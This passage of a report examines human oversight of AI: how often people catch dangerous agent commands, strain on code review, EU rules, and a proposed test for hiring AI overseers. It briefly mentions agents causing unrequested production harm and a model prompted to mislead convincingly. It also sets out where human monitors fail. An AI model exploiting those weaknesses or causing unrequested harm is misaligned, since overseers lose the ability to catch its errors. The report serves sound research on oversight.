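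Experience may not have changed how these users worked. The data covered users who had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic also did not assess whether users were right to interrupt. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in about a third of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%.

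Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction.

Measuring how many errors people catch requires knowing which actions are wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was preparing to use in place of most human approvals, blocked 89% of the same commands.

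The testers also added little to the classifier. Of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, people caught six.

Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier rejected in the experiment, but in ordinary use people reject about 3% of permission requests. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8, and they could catch half of the dangerous commands only by rejecting about 22% of the harmless ones. Telling people to be more suspicious would therefore cause many false overrides.

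The experiment can't identify good overseers either, since each tester faced only one dangerous command. The 143 people who caught theirs may have been skilled, generally cautious or lucky. Conditions probably mattered too, since testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this decline could be due to differences between testers, because someone who approves everything quickly will reach 50 requests sooner.

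The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than they would be with files they cared about. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But the low catch rate fits with how users treat the agent's requests. They reject 39% of its proposed plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan just because they want something different, so the gap doesn't prove that they judge plans better, though they evidently give plans more thought.

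Anthropic made the classifier the default for many users in August 2026. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The remaining human approvers will therefore see fewer routine commands and more of the difficult ones, so a high approval rate from before the change would be a poor guide to how well they handle this work.

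Models are also taking over some of the review of flagged sessions. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety software had flagged, to compare the harm under the classifier with the harm under manual approval. Production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their projects may explain part of the gap.

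### More code than people can review

Code reviewers see more than a single command, but AI has increased their workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, developers were proposing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each handled about twice as many changes as before.

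The share of changes that another person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no other person reviewed increased roughly ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%.

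Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so such an approval does not necessarily mean they missed an error. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But many defects never lead to a reversal, and an automated reviewer may have caught errors that the human reviewer missed. The company's records would also be a poor basis for comparing individual reviewers, because the median reviewer left written comments on only about three changes a month.

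Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 77.8% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects at 224 organizations involved in AI. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who submits AI-written code more than how reviewers treat it.

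The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of handling so many changes. Overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to adopt these tools, which could hide some of the benefit. One reviewer interviewed for the study would look at the line of code an AI comment pointed to and reach their own conclusion. This resembles the most successful form of help in the DeepMind experiments, which gave people the evidence without the verdict.

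### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system must design it so that overseers can understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

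Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Skitka's students knew that their computer aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong directives. Formal authority to override an AI can also have no practical effect. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including the sections that contain Articles 14 and 26 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement (National Law Review), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable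 now*, 2026).

The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. The committee had not published them as of July 2026, so employers had no AI Act standard that defined a test of an overseer's competence. Companies already have a separate duty to support their staff's AI literacy, but they can run a course without checking whether staff catch more errors afterwards.

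The high-risk rules would cover someone who checks an AI's ranking of job applicants, but usually not a contractor who rates chatbot answers or a programmer who approves an agent's commands. Much of the oversight at AI developers therefore falls outside the rules.

### Domain experts or oversight specialists?

Employers must also decide what overseers should be competent in. Gaube and colleagues describe two kinds of candidate, experts in the task and people trained specifically to monitor AI. A task expert can recognize that an output makes no sense and may be able to correct it. A trained monitor knows how AI systems tend to fail and might apply that knowledge to several of them.

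Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, provides some evidence that domain expertise helps. A model rated each user's expertise in the task. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Having a software job mattered less. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else. An accountant who knows exactly what a script should calculate can apparently direct the agent well without being a programmer.

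The ratings of expertise depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user. Someone who overrode the agent successfully was therefore more likely to be rated an expert, which would exaggerate the link between expertise and recovery. Most of the overall benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate, so an employer may need people who understand the task reasonably well, but not the most senior expert available.

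Domain experts also seem to need some of the specialist's knowledge. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as using their knowledge of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded. The workshops explored what overseers wanted from the interface and did not establish which approach caught the most errors.

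Faas and colleagues draw on earlier work that sets four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a risk, self-control (which fatigue can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. A short override test would mostly measure whether they know enough to recognize a risk.

The choice between experts and specialists partly depends on the level of oversight. In the framework by Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient, while a developer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's performance across thousands of patients and a compliance officer checks that the hospital is meeting its legal duties. The developer therefore has to notice patterns that no single output would show. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found that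 splitting the work could leave neither person clearly in charge of acting. Testing the two overseers separately would not reveal that problem.

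## Designing a recruitment test for AI overseers

No published study appears to have shown that a test of skill at overriding an AI predicts how well people later oversee one. A developer would have to build such a test and check that it predicts performance. The design below, including its case numbers and cutoffs, is a proposal.

The general method for designing a recruitment test is well established. Broach, Schroeder and Gildea (2019), in *Best Practices in Pilot Selection*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommend that employers analyze the job, define good performance, find reliable tests, check that the tests predict performance, set pass marks, compare the pass rates of different groups, and monitor the results. Even airlines often skip some of these steps. Broach and colleagues reviewed 15 sets of pilot tests and found that few were based on a recent job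 analysis. They found no evidence on the reliability or validity of pilot interviews.

Suppose a developer needs people to review conversations that may break its rules. An AI first reads each conversation and gives the reviewer a verdict ("breach" or "no breach") with a short explanation. The reviewer then accepts or overrides the verdict.

### Building the test

The developer first has to find out what reviewers do. It could list their tasks, have current reviewers rate how important and frequent each one is, and work out which skills a person needs on the first day. New reviewers can learn the company's rules in training, so the test should supply the rules instead of rewarding people who already know them. The test should also give candidates the same time per case that reviewers get and show them the AI's verdict at the same point.

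Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for overseers: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and working with it to outperform either alone. Someone hired to catch errors can make some false overrides, but someone hired to improve on the overall accuracy of a good AI can make very few.

The developer then has to define good performance. Broach and colleagues warn against using whatever figures are already available. For reviewers, these would probably be cases closed per hour and agreement with the AI, both of which favor people who accept everything.

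Next, the developer collects the AI's real verdicts on a random sample of conversations. Experts who haven't seen the verdicts decide which conversations were breaches. The developer shouldn't draw the sample from past overrides, because that would leave out every error that reviewers missed. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, the experts would have to check about 500 conversations to find 25 natural errors.

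Seeded errors can supply the rest, and a language model can write them. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead the user as convincingly as possible, and it gave a wrong answer, with an explanation, to a medical question it usually got right. The developer should also have the model reword some correct verdicts without changing their conclusions. Otherwise, candidates might recognize the seeded errors by their style.

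The planted errors need to vary in difficulty. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI that rates teaching videos and an experiment in which experts checked its ratings. They caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the correct ratings, which implies a d′ of about 1.1. But they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after a planted error (21%). A test should therefore record what candidates finally decide as well as what they think of the AI's output.

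| Part of the proposed test | Cases | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the AI's verdict** | 80 conversations | Solo skill and calibration |
| **With the AI's verdict** | 150 other conversations, with 50 wrong verdicts and 100 right ones | Discrimination and override threshold |

At 45 seconds per case, the test would take just under three hours. In both parts, candidates would also give the probability that each conversation is a breach. Two people may both accept a verdict of "no breach" even though one thinks there is a 5% chance of a breach and the other a 45% chance. These probabilities would let the developer calculate how each candidate would have done with a different threshold.

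Each candidate needs different conversations in the solo part and the part with the AI's verdict, because reusing them would make bad luck in the solo part look like a gain from the AI. But the developer can show each conversation with the AI's verdict to some candidates and without it to others. The developer can then measure how hard each conversation is to judge alone and how hard the AI's mistake is to catch.

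### Separating override skill from solo skill

The developer can calculate each candidate's d′ and threshold with the formulas already given, but d′ partly reflects solo skill. A statistical model can take this into account. For the conversations without a verdict, it assumes that

log-odds of being right = solo skill − difficulty of the case

For those with a verdict, it assumes that

log-odds of overriding = *s* − *t* + *w* × (*D* + *a* × solo skill + override skill)

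Here *s* is how suspicious the verdict looks to people in general, *t* is the person's threshold, and *w* is +½ if the verdict is wrong and −½ if it is right. *D* is the average person's discrimination, and *a* is how much solo skill usually helps. Override skill is what remains, and it is positive if someone separates wrong verdicts from right ones better than other people with the same solo skill.

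Suppose three candidates have average solo skill (zero on this scale), *D* is 2, and the verdicts look neither unusually suspicious nor unusually convincing (*s* is 0).

| | Threshold | Override skill | Wrong verdicts overridden | Right verdicts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average candidate** | 1 | 0 | 50% | 12% |
| **More skilled candidate** | 1 | 1 | 62% | 8% |
| **More suspicious candidate** | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 18% |

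The last two candidates catch the same share of errors, but one is better at telling errors from correct output. An employer who counted only caught errors would rate them equally.

This model belongs to the same family as the one Riedl and Weidmann used. The developer would need a pilot with perhaps a few hundred people to estimate the properties of the cases, and could then score applicants one at a time. If the pilot also showed that people with equal solo skill hardly differ in override skill, the developer could save money by testing only solo skill.

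### How many errors the test needs

To estimate reliability, the developer can split the 150 verdicts into two halves, each with 25 wrong and 50 right, and calculate every candidate's d′ on both. Suppose the two sets of scores correlate at 0.67. That is the reliability of half the test. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test *k* times as long:

new reliability = *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

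For a test twice as long, this becomes 2*r*/(1 + *r*), the form that *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses to estimate the reliability of survey results. The full test's reliability is therefore 2 × 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.80. The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

| Wrong verdicts | Right verdicts | Reliability of d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.44 |
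| 25 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 113 | 225 | 0.90 |

We would expect a correlation of about 0.67 between the halves if candidates performed like Overseer A on average and their true d′ had a standard deviation of 0.5. If the standard deviation were only 0.3, the full test's reliability would fall to about 0.59. The number of errors a test needs therefore depends on how much people's true d′ varies, which nobody has established.

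Removing solo skill from the override score also makes the score less reliable. If the two parts of the test each have a reliability of 0.80 and their scores correlate at 0.5, the part of the override score that solo skill doesn't explain has a reliability of 0.67.

The Spearman-Brown formula also doesn't account for changes from one day to the next. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* examined scores from simple perceptual tasks. When d′ was estimated from 100 trials, it correlated at 0.91 between odd and even trials but only about 0.6 between days. With 400 trials, the correlation between days rose to about 0.85. People's average confidence was much steadier, correlating at over 0.86 between days regardless of the number of trials. A developer should therefore divide the test between two days and check how well the two days' scores correlate, because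 a test on one day may select people who were just more alert than usual.

Much shorter tests can serve a narrower purpose. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, had 147 people solve logic puzzles about treating sick aliens, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People's responses to two seeded errors showed with 92% accuracy whether they were in the half that over-relied more. Easy errors worked better than hard ones, probably because almost everyone sometimes misses a hard one. But the researchers defined the two halves by people's behavior in the session's first ten minutes, which included the seeded errors. The result shows that a developer can quickly spot people who accept nearly everything, but not that two errors can rank the rest or predict who would over-rely a month later.

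### What selection could gain

A test's validity is the correlation between scores and later job performance. The FAA explains it as the slope of a line showing how much average performance rises with test scores. If an employer hires the top 10% of applicants, their scores will average about 1.76 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected job performance, compared with hiring at random, is therefore higher by

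1.76 × validity, in standard deviations of job performance

Suppose 200 people apply for 20 jobs, and their catch rates would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points if they all made false overrides at the same rate.

| Validity of the test | Gain in job performance | Extra errors caught per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.214 | 0.38 standard deviations | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 standard deviations | 8.8 |

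A validity of 0.214 would match the correlation between the main gaze score and manual control in the German monitoring test.

However, most employers already test candidates in some way. Suppose the developer's solo test has a validity of 0.40, the override test has a validity of 0.35 by itself, and the two correlate at 0.5. Using both raises the validity only to about 0.44, because the solo test already captures most of what the override test predicts. The gain rises from 0.70 to 0.77 standard deviations, or less than one extra error caught per 100.

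Too few errors also reduce the test's validity, which is its correlation with job performance. Validity equals the correlation between true skill and job performance multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. If true skill correlates at 0.5 with job performance, the test with 50 errors would have a validity of 0.45 and one with four errors 0.24.

Short tests are especially bad at identifying the best applicants. If 100 applicants who would each catch 60% of errors in the long run are tested on ten errors, about five will catch nine or ten by luck. If applicants differ in skill and the test has a reliability of 0.44, the top scorer will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the test but only about 1.7 in true skill. The developer could use the short test to eliminate the weakest applicants, then retest the rest on new cases and ignore their first scores.

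Selection can still make a large difference when a test suits the job. The FAA reports that a new set of tests for air traffic controllers, adopted in October 1981, reduced the share of trainees who left from 57% to 29%. The agency had just dismissed thousands of striking controllers, so changes in who applied may explain part of this drop. The figures also don't measure how well those who completed training did the job.

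### What could go wrong, and possible remedies

One-third of the verdicts in the proposed test are wrong, compared with 5% at work, so the rare-target effect from baggage screening would make people miss a larger share of the errors at work than in the test. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the proportion. The developer should therefore use the test to measure discrimination, not to predict a candidate's threshold at work. It should also have a group of current reviewers do a long set of cases in which 5% of the verdicts are wrong, to check that those who discriminate well in the test still do so when errors are rare.

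Candidates will be more attentive than usual because they know they are taking a test. A long session with many of the errors near the end would partly offset this. A better remedy is to hire people for a probationary period and seed errors into their ordinary work.

The AI errors in the test also go out of date, so a candidate might do well by knowing the quirks of a model that the developer is about to retire. With each new model, the developer could replace part of the test and have the same reviewers take both versions. If the two sets of scores hardly correlate, the old test was measuring familiarity with the old model.

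Some candidates will use an AI to pass an online test. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) advises researchers who test people remotely to record how they checked for outside help and what those checks could have missed. The developer could retest finalists in a supervised room. It should also give the whole test to several AI models. If a second model catches almost every error and makes few false overrides, the developer may not need to hire a person for this work.

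The test could also be unfair to some groups. For example, a strict time limit might exclude people who read English slowly, even if the job doesn't require speed. Broach and colleagues explain that, under US federal guidelines as they stood in 2019, a group's pass rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact if it was less than four-fifths of the highest group's. In their example, 62% of Black applicants and 84% of white applicants pass, a ratio of 74%, which is below the threshold. An employer could still use the test if it was valid and no equally valid alternative with less impact was available at reasonable cost. Adverse impact is hard to judge from small numbers. If 12 of 100 applicants from one group get the job and eight of 100 from another, the ratio is 67%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

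According to the guide to selection methods that Broach and colleagues reproduce, realistic work samples and cognitive tests both have high validity. Work samples are more expensive but have low adverse impact, while cognitive tests have a high adverse impact on minorities.

Experts may also disagree about whether a conversation is a breach. The developer could keep only the conversations that nearly all of them agree on, but this would remove many of the cases where a reviewer's judgment matters most. The EduPanel study defined the correct rating in five ways, and experts' ability to detect errors held up under all five. A developer could also score candidates under several definitions and check whether their ranking changes. For disputed conversations, it could compare a candidate's probability with the share of experts who saw a breach, though this would measure agreement with the range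 of expert opinion rather than skill at catching definite errors.

### Long action sequences and work that people can't check

An agent may take dozens of actions before a person looks at its work, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Suppose that at step 8 an agent mistakes dollar prices for euros, at step 20 it uses the figures in a report, and at step 40 it emails the report to customers. Every step after step 8 may look reasonable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes several ways this can happen, including errors that stay in the agent's working data, errors that cause further errors, and gradual drift from the original goal.

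A test for this job would need to record more than whether candidates rejected the final result, such as whether they stopped the agent before any harm occurred, how many steps they took to notice the problem, and whether they found where it began. Finding the origin matters because someone who corrects only the email will leave the wrong prices in the data. The test would also need sequences without errors, to count how often candidates stop the agent unnecessarily.

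A reliable test takes a long time because each candidate must review many separate sequences. At 20 minutes each, 50 sequences with errors and 100 without would take 50 hours. Putting several errors in one sequence would only partly solve this, because a candidate who misunderstands the task may miss all of them for the same reason. The developer could instead use shorter excerpts that begin partway through, with a summary of what happened earlier. These would suit many existing jobs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

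Some AI work is too difficult for people to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors may be harder to find in AI-generated research than in human research, because they may not resemble human errors and because training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to reviewers. Reviewers may also have to check large amounts of this research quickly.

The developer could test candidates on problems that they can't solve but whose answers are known, such as a proof that a computer has checked or an experiment that researchers later ran. Candidates could use AI tools, and could answer "I can't verify this" instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's work. A good overseer would use that answer mostly for work that was wrong or doubtful. However, any flaw that an expert deliberately adds to the work is one that a person can understand, so high scores would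 be weak evidence that a candidate could catch errors that no person would think of.

### Other ways to get better decisions

Selection needs to be weighed against changes that help everyone already in the job. Training reduced how often Skitka's students followed wrong directives by about 21 percentage points, and heatmaps reduced how often the Milan radiologists followed altered recommendations by 18 points. Neither figure accounts for false overrides, but both are much larger than the 8.8 points from a very good selection test.

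In their re-analysis of earlier studies, Berger and colleagues found that AI explanations were associated with better joint human-AI results when people were also told the right answers, and with worse results when they weren't. People may need this feedback to learn when a persuasive explanation is wrong. A developer could therefore show reviewers the correct verdict for some cases before spending money on better explanations.

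The same test makes it easy to check whether reviewers do better with more time per case. The developer could give half of a group of current reviewers twice as long and compare their discrimination with the other half's. If doubling the time helps as much as selection would, the developer can compare the cost of the extra hours with the cost of recruiting ten applicants for every job.

A test score can also determine what help people receive instead of whether they get the job. In a second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues used two seeded errors to identify over-reliers, then hid the AI's advice from them when the AI was uncertain. This made the over-reliers more accurate, while the other participants did about equally well with every kind of help. But the researchers assumed that the AI was uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong, and a real AI's confidence is a much less reliable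 sign of whether its advice is right.

Developers can also choose AI systems that are easier to oversee. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's. Choosing the second system would reduce the hours of review by about a quarter.

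Pairing overseers doubles the cost but can catch more errors. Suppose two people each catch 60% of errors and override 10% of right outputs, and either can reject an output. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84% of errors and override 19% of right outputs, which raises d′ from 1.53 to about 1.87. The benefit is smaller if they miss the same errors, and majority voting can make detection worse. When the students in the experiment by Epping and colleagues missed more than half of the rare cancerous cells, a majority vote of seven missed an even larger share.

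Finally, the developer could stop people from overriding the AI. The more skilled candidate in the earlier example overrides 62% of wrong verdicts and 8% of right ones. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, this candidate would reduce accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Hiring them makes sense only if a missed error does at least 2.5 times as much harm as a false override. Otherwise, the developer could allow overrides only when the reviewer can point to a relevant fact that the AI didn't have.

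### Checks on the job

The developer should keep testing reviewers after it hires them. Hunter and colleagues propose "reliance drills", in which an employer secretly makes an AI's output worse and sees whether the user notices. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. With one planted error per working day, the standard error of a reviewer's catch rate would be about 11 percentage points after a month and 3 after a year. To measure false overrides too, the developer would have to include outputs it knows to be right.

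Drills can cause harm. In the proposed job, the software could cancel any decision based on a seeded error before it affected a user. Hunter and colleagues recommend that doctors be able to suspend drills when the risk is too high, and that some organizations, such as those controlling nuclear weapons, run them only in training. They also recommend talking to staff after each drill, since people who feel tricked may become anxious or start rejecting the AI's output too often. The proposal is sensible, but they present no data on whether drills improve oversight.

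Retesting is also useful because people may lose their skill at working alone if they always work with an AI. The best-known evidence is *Augmentation or erosion?*, a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centers. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some before their centers introduced it and some after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

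However, the patients and other conditions may have changed too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections, including that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

A newer trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

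| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced endoscopists** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced endoscopists** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before, which is reassuring, but the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Among the inexperienced endoscopists, ordinary learning during the study could have hidden a loss.

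In a short experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles in three phases. Everyone worked alone in the first and last phases, and some could ask for AI help in the second. Among those who used the help, performance in the second phase overestimated how well they later did alone. People chose how much help to request, so other differences between them may explain part of this. The AI was always right, so nobody got practice at catching its errors.

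Trattner cites a four-week study by Rani and colleagues that tested people on new items immediately after they used an AI. Their accuracy declined from week to week, but the study had no comparison group without AI. He also cites a study by Karny and colleagues that found no loss of skill. Because these results differ, a developer should measure skill loss among its own staff.

An annual retest could repeat both parts of the recruitment test with new cases. Trattner distinguishes how much worse people do when their AI is taken away from how much using it has changed what they can do alone. A reviewer who does worse without the AI may have lost no skill, because the AI was helping. To detect a loss of skill, the developer would need each person's solo score from before they started, and ideally a comparison group that regularly practiced without the AI.

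### The study that would show whether the test works

As a quick first check, an employer could give the test to current reviewers and compare their scores with their performance at work. This would reveal obvious problems, but experience could have improved both scores and performance. Broach and colleagues describe a stronger method, in which an employer tests applicants, ignores the scores when hiring, and later checks whether the scores predicted performance.

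The proposed study would follow 300 new overseers from several companies, since few developers hire that many for one job. All applicants would take the override test, a solo test, a reasoning test and a confidence test. The companies would hire by their usual methods, and neither managers nor the new overseers would see the override scores.

Over the next six months, each overseer would receive one seeded error and two outputs known to be right per working day, mixed in with ordinary cases, for a total of about 120 errors and 240 right outputs. The main measure would be discrimination on these cases. The researchers would also calculate the total harm from each person's mistakes, because someone with good discrimination can still override the AI too often or too rarely. The companies would change to a new AI model after three months so the researchers could check whether early scores still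 predicted performance. Everyone would then retake the test with new cases.

The researchers should decide in advance how much the override test must improve predictions of performance to be worth using. Suppose the other three tests explain 16% of the variation in performance, and the companies would use the override test only if it explained at least two percentage points more. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between override scores and performance among people with equal results on the other tests. With 300 overseers, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.11 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.30 would be a clear success, but 0.10 would be inconclusive because the true correlation could be large enough to be useful or close to zero.

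The test would fail if the estimate were near zero, since that would rule out a worthwhile improvement. It would also fail if it stopped being predictive when the AI model changed, or if people's scores six months apart correlated at less than about 0.5. In any of these cases, the companies should select overseers by the other tests and spend the money on training, better interfaces or more time per case.
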